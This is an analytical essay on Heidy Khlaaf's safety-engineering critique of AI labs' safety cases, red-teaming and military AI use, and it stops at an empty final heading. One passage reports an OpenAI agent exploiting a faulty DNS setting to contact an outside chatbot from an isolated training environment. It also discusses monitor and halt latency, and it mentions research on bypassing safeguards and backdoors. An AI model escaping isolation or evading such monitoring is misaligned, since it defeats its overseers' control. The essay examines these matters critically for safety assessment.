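# Heidy Khlaaf's safety-engineering critique of AI labs' safety claims

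## Khlaaf's career and the safety-engineering method she defends

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, a New York research institute critical of the large technology companies. She argues that AI companies have borrowed terms from safety-critical engineering, the discipline behind nuclear plants and passenger aircraft, without doing the work those terms refer to. She considers this most damaging when armed forces adopt commercial AI models.

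### Career

Khlaaf worked in safety engineering before she moved to AI. Her doctorate, at University College London, was in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. By 2019 she was a research consultant at Adelard, a British safety consultancy. According to GitHub's *Leader spotlight* (2019), she checked software there for nuclear power plants, avionics, medical devices and autonomous systems.

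Journalists introduce Khlaaf as "a former OpenAI safety engineer", as in a September 2026 article on the AI Now Institute's press page. Two other sources support this description. The host of the podcast *Decoder* said she was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, in an introduction the AI Now Institute republished as *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, lists her as a co-author. She was by then at the drone company Zipline, and a footnote places her work "while at OpenAI". None of these sources calls her a contractor, but none gives the terms of her contract, so her formal status remains unconfirmed.

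Her main work there was a hazard analysis of Codex, published with four OpenAI authors in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022). A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could cause harm, what would trigger each one, and how serious the harm would be. Engineers analysing an aircraft start with a fair idea of what aircraft can do, but nobody had that for Codex, so the team tested its abilities first. Codex handled two or three interdependent variables but did poorly with four or more, and it never produced correct code for tasks that needed several processes to synchronise.

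The team used those results to set the likelihood ratings. It gave the risk of Codex helping someone build an aerospace or weapons system the highest severity and the lowest frequency, because the model could write only short, tightly specified pieces of code. The team expected such ratings to become outdated as models improved, so it prescribed continuous re-evaluation. In its scheme, a capability test is an input to the hazard analysis and cannot replace it, and much of Khlaaf's later criticism depends on this distinction.

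She then directed machine-learning assurance at Trail of Bits, a New York security firm. While there, she led cyber evaluations for the launch of the UK's AI Safety Institute, according to her AI Now Institute biography, *Heidy Khlaaf*. The biography also describes her Codex framework as "now a de facto methodology used across AI labs", but gives no evidence. That description is hard to reconcile with her complaint that the labs have abandoned the method. She has been at AI Now since 2024, as Weihe notes in *AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*, an interview and profile.

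### The terms

A hazard is a condition that can lead a system to cause harm. Risk combines the probability that a hazard leads to harm with the severity of that harm. Ice on a road is a hazard, and the risk depends on how many cars use the road and how fast they go. In engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming people, the environment or assets. This includes harm from a system that works as intended, so Khlaaf refuses to equate safety with alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match human intentions or values.

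Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society or person is willing to bear. A risk threshold is a limit based on that tolerance, above which someone must act and below which they may accept the risk. Engineers also follow the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which means reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, Khlaaf's 2023 comments to a US government agency, describes how regulators use one. A company seeking a licence chooses the tests and analyses to support its argument. Assessors judge the quality of the development process and independently examine the product. The regulator grants the licence only if it is satisfied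 with the argument. Makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body, already submit safety cases to the US Food and Drug Administration. *Trail of Bits's Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI*, a companion submission by Brown and Khlaaf to the White House science office, adds that a safety claim must be precise enough that someone could show it to be false.

In the same comments, Khlaaf called the full safety-engineering process too rigorous for AI that is not mission-critical. She wanted each sector's existing rules to govern the AI used in that sector, and she opposed a general licensing scheme for AI because she thought it would cover a lot of ordinary software.

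### An operational design domain for each use

A safety case needs a stated use and environment, but a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that people can adapt to many tasks, has neither. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed filling this gap with the operational design domain (ODD), a concept from self-driving cars. An ODD describes the conditions in which a system's designers intend it to work properly. Driving safely on a highway in clear weather doesn't show that a car is safe on city streets or in storms.

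The proposal was partly a repair of her own earlier work. She wrote that the Codex framework left it unclear how to run an assessment across many applications, and that its list of hazard sources was too general to support a systematic search. Her replacement has assessors describe each use under five headings:

- Application. She lists 17 sample domains, among them human health, law, journalism and defence. A general model needs a separate assessment for each intended use, because the same fault can have different causes and consequences in each.
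- Users. This covers the people who operate the system, those whose data went into it, those who labelled the data and those about whom it makes predictions. Where a company promises a "human in the loop", assessors must say which of nine roles that person plays, since the phrase often hides the fact that nobody has decided.
- Vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm arises or spreads: a sensor, the training data, the model itself, the interface, the arrangements for maintenance.
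- Protected characteristics such as race, age and disability, because most of the harms that researchers have identified from machine learning fall disproportionately on protected groups.
- Assets, including data, computing power, money and staff, which a security failure could compromise.

Assessors go through every heading, even those that look irrelevant, and search for hazards that arise when the entries interact.

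Khlaaf defends assessing AI models one use at a time with a comparison to aircraft certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and no authority certifies vehicles in general. She therefore thinks it unproductive to assume that evaluators must work out how to evaluate a general model for every conceivable task before assessing it for one.

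The comparison with aircraft supports the point that evidence from one use does not carry over to another, but it is less useful for deciding who does the assessing. An aircraft maker knows what its aircraft is for before it applies for a certificate, whereas the developer of a general model sells access to customers who think of the uses afterwards. Khlaaf intends her framework for those customers too, but they will often know little about how the developer trained the model, and her own worked example depends on that knowledge.

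### One assessment, step by step

The example in the appendix to the 2023 paper is a neural network that classifies skin images as cancerous or not. The example starts with the operating conditions: the application is human health, the person who could be exposed to the hazard is an end user, the vector is training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the asset is data.

The hazard is that the training set does not properly represent some groups of people. The trigger is someone using the classifier on skin that is not white. The effect is that the system is more likely to label a cancer benign or miss it altogether.

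The assessor then rates severity from 1 to 4. Catastrophic (1) covers death and permanent total disability. Critical (2) covers consequential errors affecting many people, and discrimination that may lead to mental or physical harm. Major (3) covers injury or consequential errors affecting a few people, and minor (4) means no long-term harm. The assessor rates frequency as frequent (A), probable (B), occasional (C), remote (D) or improbable (E). Khlaaf rated the classifier 2B, critical and probable. Khlaaf and colleagues set out what follows from each combination in their decision rules for Codex.

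| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 2: critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 3: major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
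| 4: minor | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means the operator must stop and fix the problem immediately, while "undesirable" means upper management decides whether to accept the risk. A 2B rating therefore means the classifier should not be in use.

Khlaaf left the fields for mitigation and reassessment blank, so the following example is an illustration. Suppose the developer adds many images of darker skin to the training set and measures the rate of missed cancers separately for each skin tone, and the clinic agrees to use the classifier only on skin tones for which that rate is known. If harmful misses fall from probable to remote, the index moves to 2D, which still requires a management decision. To leave that band, the hazard would have to become either improbable or less severe. Having a dermatologist examine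 everyone the classifier clears could reduce severity, because fewer of its errors would do lasting harm. Each measure becomes a safety requirement. The assessor recalculates the index and repeats the process until no undesirable risk remains.

Khlaaf gave no reason for choosing a rating of 2 over 1, although a missed melanoma can kill. Both ratings forbid use at frequency B, but the choice matters if mitigation lowers the frequency to C. Management then decides whether to allow a classifier rated 2, while one rated 1 remains forbidden.

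The Codex analysis rates hazards before and after controls are applied. Of the three sample hazards in its table, two started at 2B: code that encodes bias against some groups, and insecure code that the model produces when the programmer's own code already contains a bug. Controls such as usage policies for the first and automatic code-checking tools for the second moved both to 2C, a rating at which OpenAI's upper management would have made the final decision on each risk. Khlaaf and her co-authors also called it an open question how much each control actually lowers the index.

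### Safety integrity levels

A letter and a numeral are enough to rank hazards against each other, but for a reactor or an aircraft, engineers also want a failure rate. Where a hazard needs reducing, they add a safety function, such as a system that shuts the reactor down when it overheats, and assign it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The level limits how often the function may fail when it is needed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) gives the usual bands. A SIL 1 function may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and each higher level divides those figures by ten, down to 0.001% to 0.01% at SIL 4.

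An illustration, with invented numbers, shows where a level comes from. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once a year, every failure of the safety function in that situation causes an accident, and society accepts one such accident in 5,000 years. Then:

allowed failure probability = accepted accidents per year ÷ dangerous situations per year = (1/5,000) ÷ 1 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

That lies between 0.01% and 0.1%, so the function must meet SIL 3. If the dangerous situation arose ten times a year, the allowance would shrink to 0.002% and the function would need SIL 4. If it arose once in ten years, the allowance would rise to 0.2% and SIL 2 would be enough.

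Engineers can estimate how often the dangerous situation will arise, but they cannot get the figure of one accident in 5,000 years by measuring the machine.

### Who sets the threshold

Khlaaf draws on Chauncey Starr for the question of who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Starr was an American engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial reactors, and he helped found probabilistic risk analysis. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, he held that risk analysis mixes questions that science can answer with questions of public policy. He thought that technologists in a democracy should only quantify the risk, and that elected and appointed decision-makers, attentive to public opinion, should choose how much of it to accept. He regarded letting technical experts make that choice as a mark of an autocratic society.

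He also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. On an individual scale, each further day that the same person suffers counts for more than the last, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. On a societal scale, only the total matters, though engineers now use the term for the probability of events that kill many people at once. Starr thought that autocracies and military organisations rely too heavily on the societal scale, while democracies mix the two. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people already accept in daily life.

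Khlaaf needs Starr for two reasons. First, without an outside threshold, the company selling the system ends up choosing its own. She warned in her 2023 comments that the absence of enforceable thresholds means accepting those of parties "with self-interest" in deployment. This happens easily, as in the Codex framework, where OpenAI's upper management rules on undesirable risks. She still allows companies to set their own thresholds for low-harm products. Second, Starr is hard for her opponents to dismiss. He helped develop the Hiroshima bomb, thought President Truman was right to use it, and worked during a nuclear arms race, so nobody can attribute his scruples to a gentler time.

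Starr's authority is limited, though, because he says much more about who should decide than about what they should decide for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West admit that making those decisions could take years or decades. They also state that broad democratic deliberation largely set the American thresholds, but they describe little of that deliberation. The only number they quote is one that Starr, a technologist, proposed. This is consistent with his rule, because proposing a number is different from deciding on it, but it suggests that experts shape thresholds more than the rule implies.

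Khlaaf and Myers West reject some people's view that an AI system in a safety-critical use need only do as well as the average human, because AI systems fail in ways that are unlike human failures and harder to predict. This is a good reason to distrust a comparison of averages, but the comparison is still relevant where a person would otherwise do the same job.

### The probabilities nobody can yet estimate

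Khlaaf conceded in 2023 that her method has a gap, because nobody yet knows how to estimate the probability of many machine-learning failures, and she put estimating likelihoods outside the scope of her paper. Engineers can measure how often hardware parts wear out or break at random. Ordinary software fails systematically, with the same flaw producing the same fault whenever the conditions recur, so developers rely on stricter design, checking and testing as the required SIL rises. Neither approach transfers well to a neural network. Its design determines how it learns but not what it will learn, and many techniques that build confidence in ordinary code, including formal verification, have no mature equivalent for a trained model.

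A narrow ODD helps because it gives testers something definite to sample. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails no more than 0.02% of the time, they would need about 15,000 independent trials without a failure (these figures are again illustrative). That is feasible for a skin classifier. It is harder to make the trials resemble the patients the classifier will be used on, and the hazard in Khlaaf's example is that the data did not resemble them.

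In the interview with Weihe, Khlaaf concludes that AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications that demand precision. This follows readily where the law puts the burden of proof on the applicant, as nuclear licensing does, because a company that cannot estimate the failure rate cannot show that it meets the threshold. It follows less easily elsewhere, because an unknown probability is not necessarily high. Khlaaf also faults security scoring systems and measures of alignment for being subjective, but the B in 2B is, for now, an expert's judgement. Until someone finds a way to estimate these frequencies, her risk index is open to the same complaint.

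## Her charge that AI labs misuse the terms safety, red-teaming and safety case

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI labs of "safety revisionism", their name for replacing established safety terms and methods with weaker ones. They think the words matter because officials rely on them. An official who approves military equipment knows what a safety case should contain, and may assume that a lab's document contains the same things because the lab calls it a safety case.

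Khlaaf and Myers West also think that misusing the word "safety" does political harm. JD Vance, the US vice president, said in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building, and his first example was "reliable power plants". Khlaaf and Myers West answer that safety engineering is what makes power plants reliable, and that the AI field's use of the word has obscured this. They may overstate the word's influence, since a politician who wants fewer rules for AI would probably dislike compulsory hazard analyses too.

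### Alignment and safety

In systems engineering, a requirement states what a system must do to satisfy the people it serves. Khlaaf argued in 2023 that alignment is a requirement of this kind. Engineers add separate safety requirements to prevent the harm a system could do while meeting the others. For example, a self-driving taxi might be required to take each passenger to the right address by the quickest legal route. It could meet that requirement every time and still hit a cyclist, so the engineers add a requirement about braking. Khlaaf thinks AI developers skip this step and treat a model as safe if it does what they intended.

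She also says that alignment is not part of safety, which is hard to reconcile with her own definition. She defines safety to cover both harm from the intent itself and harm from failing to meet it. If the taxi has learned to follow painted lines instead of the road, and follows them into a building site, it has failed to do what its designers intended, and that failure is a hazard. Khlaaf and alignment researchers both worry that developers cannot dictate what a model learns. She is right that evidence of alignment cannot establish safety, but alignment failures belong in a hazard analysis, and research that makes them rarer reduces risk. She partly accepts this, since she lets assessors include alignment properties in an operational design domain.

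Khlaaf and Myers West also object that alignment researchers attribute autonomy to models on speculative grounds and test them in hypothetical scenarios. That objection was stronger in 2025 than it is now. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a search task in an isolated training environment exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. An assessor could enter this in Khlaaf's hazard table without deciding whether the agent had intentions. The hazard is an agent that will use any open route to finish its task, the trigger is the faulty DNS setting, and the effect is that data leaves the isolated environment.

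OpenAI, too, now distinguishes alignment from safety. Its November 2026 document *Managing frontier AI risk* lists alignment as one of four safeguards, alongside sandboxing (restricting what a model can reach), blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI admits nobody can rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at the current state of research. OpenAI's reason is that alignment doesn't work well enough yet, whereas Khlaaf would want a hazard analysis even for a perfectly aligned model. OpenAI also gives alignment more weight once it releases a model to the public, when the number of uses, and of hazards that come from them, grows fastest.

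### Borrowed techniques

Khlaaf also criticised *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a 2020 auditing framework by Raji, Smart and colleagues, for adopting hardware techniques without noting how they differ from those for whole systems and software. One of these techniques is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list each component of a machine, the ways it could fail and what each failure would do. The difference matters because FMEA relies on measured rates of random breakdown, which a trained model doesn't have, and misses harm that a system causes while every component works.

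Two years later, though, Khlaaf and Myers West listed FMEA among the established activities that belong in a safety case and that labs should not replace with red-teaming. The two positions are compatible if FMEA covers the servers, sensors and other hardware around the model, and Khlaaf said in 2023 that FMEA belongs inside a wider analysis. But the later paper doesn't repeat the distinction, so a reader could take it as recommending FMEA for models, which she had earlier ruled out.

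Computer security teams use scoring schemes such as DREAD to rank software vulnerabilities, partly by how easily an attacker could find and exploit them. Some developers of bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find faults, have used similar scores to rank the harms an AI system might cause. Khlaaf objects that security means protecting a system from its surroundings, whereas safety concerns the harm a system does to what is around it. The skin-cancer classifier in her worked example misses cancers without any attacker, so a score for ease of attack can't measure that danger.

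However, many of the harms that labs worry about involve an attacker, such as someone seeking help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and security methods suit those cases. Khlaaf accepts that a threat can be a kind of hazard and that a threat model can inform a safety assessment, so she mainly disagrees with labs that stop at threat modeling.

Khlaaf disputes "red-teaming" more than any other borrowed term. In security it means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect an intruder and respond, whereas in AI it usually means probing a model for harmful outputs and then adjusting the model. She considers the AI practice closer to boundary or stress testing, in which engineers feed a system unusual inputs to uncover unknown failures. She and Myers West add that AI red-teaming doesn't state the context in which harm should be judged, and that the safeguards it produces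 have repeatedly proved brittle.

Even under a better name, red-teaming could reveal a hazard but not how often it occurs in ordinary use, because red-teamers choose inputs that they expect to cause trouble. If 40 of their 1,000 prompts produce dangerous answers (the numbers are invented), a risk assessor can't infer how often ordinary users will receive one, and needs another source for that frequency.

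Some of OpenAI's recent red-teaming is closer to the security meaning. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet and break out of its isolated research environment, which is a staged attack on its own defences. The September incident also tested the response. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the job, the sort of delay a security red team would look for.

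### Safety cases

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the threshold should come first and that the safety case should then show that a system meets it. They accuse Google DeepMind of reversing this order in its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, which referred to "a robustness target set based on a safety case". They also fault DeepMind for treating the safety case as one more mitigation, when it should identify the hazards and show that the mitigations are good enough.

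DeepMind's wording has a more charitable reading, because engineers routinely derive targets for parts of a system from a limit on the whole. Suppose a lab must let through no more than one in a million requests for help with a weapon, and a filter stops 99% of such requests before they reach the model. Then:

allowed failure rate of the model's refusals = (1/1,000,000) ÷ (1/100) = 1/10,000

The robustness target of one in 10,000 comes from the safety argument, but the limit of one in a million doesn't, and Khlaaf and Myers West are right to ask who chose that limit. The calculation also assumes that a request that gets past the filter is no more likely than any other to get past the model, which is doubtful when an attacker has found wording that gets past both.

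Anthropic's version of a safety case is the "affirmative case". According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the company intends it to support the claim that its models will not autonomously try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. They object that Anthropic attaches no numbers to this claim and doesn't define "catastrophe", "undermine" or "autonomously". The missing definitions are the more serious problem, because nobody can test a claim whose terms are undefined. Numbers matter less at this stage, because if Anthropic defined "undermine" as, say, disabling a monitor, a reviewer could look for attempts without knowing how probable they were.

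They also think some writers on AI have misunderstood a familiar criticism of safety cases, that developers look for evidence in their own favour. Safety engineers deal with this through "defeaters", statements that would invalidate the argument if true, which the developer has to list and answer.

The charge that AI researchers have redefined "safety case" is harder to sustain outside the two labs' policies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is "safe enough in a given operational context". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) refers to systems that are "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Both definitions are close to Khlaaf's.

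In a footnote, Khlaaf and Myers West credit Habli and colleagues with trying, in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), to make general safety arguments easier to verify. But they object that the proposal contains no concrete risk thresholds and leaves the acceptable level of risk to "AI advisors". They accept the use of safety-case notation for other kinds of reasoning under the broader name "assurance case". In military settings, though, they think "safety case" implies compliance with military standards that the labs' frameworks don't meet.

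By September 2026 one lab, OpenAI, had accepted much of this criticism. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The paper called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

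Seven weeks later, OpenAI described safeguards that differ across three stages of a model's life, 日本時事新聞 reports. They give some idea of how much work OpenAI still has to do.

| Stage | Use | Environment | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and research | Isolated systems without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work | The internet, company Slack, source code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
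| External deployment | Many kinds of task, by individuals and organisations | Varies with the customer | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

The research stage comes closest to what Khlaaf wants, because the use is fairly definite and OpenAI controls the environment. A safety case is therefore more promising for a training run than for a public release, where customers choose both the use and the environment.

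The threshold is the weakest part of every stage. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. The company's own Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but OpenAI is still judging itself against a standard it chose.

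### Thresholds the labs set for themselves

Since at least 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy, has barred the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them. Khlaaf objects that "sufficiently" has no meaning until someone specifies how much risk may remain, and that OpenAI shouldn't be the one to decide that.

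New legislation increasingly treats policies like this as a means of holding AI companies accountable, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover models that fall under California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. In it, OpenAI cites ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, as one influence on its approach. Khlaaf had named a draft of that standard in 2023 as an example of what people confuse with a risk assessment. A company can follow the standard and manage its processes well, but regulators would still need an assessment of the particular model.

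The labs' strongest promises were to halt development if worrying capabilities appeared before a lab had suitable safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes these commitments. By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their commitments to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+.

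Axios points out that several panel members are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Their involvement is a reason to treat the grades with some caution, but it matters less for the finding on pauses, which anyone can check against the companies' old and new policies.

Khlaaf saw a commercial motive in Anthropic's 2026 revision of its scaling policy. "This is a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business," she said in a news story that the AI Now Institute excerpted. She thought Anthropic had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to everyday harms such as chatbot errors, and that it was now dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests. The revision alone doesn't establish a commercial motive, because a company might also abandon a promise to pause if it thought a pause by one lab would only help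 less careful rivals.

Her criticism also differs from that of the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers treat the old commitments as real protections that the labs have eroded. If Khlaaf is right that the thresholds behind them were never well founded, the labs have given up much less. I think she undervalues the promises, though, because even a vague commitment to stop gave employees and outsiders something to hold a company to.

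In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of its safety rules, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A defender of voluntary thresholds can point out that no regulator ordered the pause. Khlaaf's side can answer that the company was rewriting its rules just as its models approached the highest tier. Both descriptions are fair, because a company can take its own threshold seriously and still be free to change it.

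OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed a starting point for safety standards that labs would share. This would fit Starr's division of labour if public authorities then decided what to adopt. If only the labs agreed on the standards, Khlaaf's objection would still apply.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

Khlaaf admits that nobody can yet estimate many of these probabilities, and this is the main difficulty for her criticism of the labs. In 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West faulted the labs for lacking the quantified risk tolerances that a verifiable argument would need. A lab could agree with her on both points and still have no way to meet this standard.

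Her position implies that regulators should refuse to certify such systems for critical uses, but refusing certification does little about risks that arise before anyone applies for it. For example, the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

Others have drawn on the same industries to address that earlier stage. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adapts practices from aviation and nuclear power, and recommends that developers do risk-management work before the final training run, when it is less of a burden. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in 2026 and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, with nuclear-style discipline applied to the lab as well as to the product (reported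 in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

Developers can also measure some safeguards without knowing how likely the hazard is. OpenAI's central control system stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, 日本時事新聞 reports. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it doesn't depend on each researcher's code. For frontier models, output also stops if the control system becomes unavailable, a feature engineers would call fail-safe.

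The 35-second figure measures how quickly the system halts, but a safety integrity level (SIL) is based on how often a function fails. OpenAI could measure that too. About 300 test halts in a row without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less than 1% of the time, the upper limit for SIL 2. The tests would have to resemble real emergencies, including ones in which a model interferes with the halt.

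They would also leave out the time before anyone gives the order, which was most of the delay in September. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, so an assessor would want to know how often the monitors fail to detect this.

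## Her objections to commercial AI models in military systems

Khlaaf regards defence standards as among the strictest in engineering, and she objects that armed forces are adopting commercial AI models without applying those standards. *Mind the Gap* (2024) sets out the first part of this objection. Khlaaf wrote it with Sarah Myers West, her colleague at AI Now, and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. The paper is about intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, military functions known together as ISTAR.

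### From training data to target lists

The paper begins with American policy, which in 2024 focused on the risk that an AI model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. It also called for oversight of who holds a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that this focus on hypothetical weapons drew attention away from armies' existing use of AI for ISTAR.

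Their evidence for that use is Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three systems that informed Israel's targeting in Gaza. They note that none of the three is a foundation model, though Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* describes Lavender and Where's Daddy as foundation models. For foundation models, the paper relied largely on sales pitches, such as a proposal to use images from OpenAI's DALL-E to help military computers recognise targets. Its claim that commercial models would also be used for targeting was therefore a forecast, and it proved correct. By 2026 the US military was using Anthropic's Claude to rank targets in Iran, according to Air Force Times. Claude worked inside the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the software company Palantir.

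The claim about personal data has less support. Developers train foundation models on personal data, some scraped from websites and some bought from data brokers. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that this makes a model a link between commercial data and target lists. Researchers have shown that outsiders can recover some training data from a model, but the paper gives no case of an army finding a target that way. In its nearest example, a face-search service found web pages about a stranger, and a language model extracted the person's name and job from them. The personal data came from the search, so removing such data from the training set would not have prevented the identification.

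Lavender also depended on surveillance of a population. Whittaker told Defense One that Ukraine couldn't build an equivalent because it has no such detailed data on Russians. Her example suggests that the data an army feeds into a system matters more than what a commercial model learned in training.

Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that compute thresholds can't address this problem. They remarked that almost no existing model passed 10²⁶ operations, but that is now out of date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above that threshold. It projected about 30 by the start of 2027, or between 10 and 80 under other assumptions. Epoch AI also considers training compute a useful proxy for capability, whereas Khlaaf and colleagues call the correlation false. Their conclusion about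 ISTAR doesn't depend on rejecting the correlation, because a small model trained on military images could be good at finding vehicles and never come near the threshold.

Khlaaf and her co-authors go too far in calling the debate about withholding weights futile, because withholding them still makes an adversary's work harder. Attackers can learn a good deal about a model by querying it, and can train imitations on its answers. But *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, one of the studies cited in support, describes taking only part of a model, which is less useful than having all of it.

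The last claim is that commercial models give adversaries new ways to attack military systems. Experiments support this well, since researchers have bypassed models' safeguards, tampered with the public data that models learn from, and hidden unwanted behaviour in them. An army that builds on a commercial model inherits these weaknesses and relies on a supply chain of data and hired labour that it can't inspect. The US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, had already said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". The paper doesn't document such an attack on a military system in the field, so the scale of the danger in war is an inference.

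### Personal data, traceability and separate models

Khlaaf and colleagues want governments to treat personal information in training data as a national security risk. They think restrictions on selling Americans' sensitive data to hostile countries should extend to models trained on that data. They also want to limit governments' ability to buy data from brokers when obtaining it would otherwise require a warrant. OpenAI later accepted a narrow version of this last proposal when, as Palazzolo reported, it amended its Pentagon contract to bar domestic surveillance using commercially obtained data.

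Their second demand is mandatory traceability, which means documenting everything that goes into a system throughout its development and manufacture. The Pentagon's AI principles already include traceability, but they are voluntary.

The case for traceability, including records of how soldiers use a system, has since grown stronger. In March 2026, Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* reported that a US military spokesperson said the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular strikes. Khlaaf considers such a record trivial to engineer. Without it, investigators can't compare strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't, and they can't check her claims about civilian harm or the military's claims about precision against the outcomes.

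The paper also recommends that governments assess whether they could build military models without basing them on commercial ones. It cautions that these models would still make mistakes and could still reveal their training data through their answers.

### Testing for a mission

In their 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Myers West turned from security to testing. Military engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its safety specifications, from validation, which checks that it serves its purpose in its operating environment without unacceptable risk. For a model that translates intercepted phone calls, verification might confirm that it sends every doubtful passage to a linguist, as its specification requires. Validation would test whether analysts working with noisy calls in a local dialect get a correct account of what the speakers said.

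General benchmarks can't show that a model meets its specification or suits its mission, because their designers didn't start from either. Foundation models perform poorly in Arabic, for instance, and a good average over many tasks could hide that. A benchmark can still rule out a model without a field exercise, for example if the model can't translate clear Arabic. But a model that passes still needs war games, simulations and live exercises, and then repeated checks once it is in service.

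Khlaaf and Myers West accuse the Pentagon of skipping this work. In August 2023 the Pentagon created Task Force Lima to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" generative AI, according to the *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) from its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Khlaaf and Myers West say the task force evaluated general capabilities when it should have drawn on established defence practice. AFCEA reported that in December 2024 the Pentagon closed the task force and set up the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell with an initial $100 million. The cell runs pilots in the warfighting and management areas that Lima had identified.

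The Pentagon's account is more favourable. Its AI chief, Radha Plumb, said the task force had finished its recommendations in 12 months instead of the planned 18, and Breaking Defense (2024) noted that they included work to safeguard the technology. Rapid pilots aren't necessarily careless, since a pilot can serve as a field test if someone decides beforehand what result would end it. Khlaaf and Myers West make a stronger point when they note that the Pentagon had published few details of how the new cell would carry out tests.

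### Errors that accumulate

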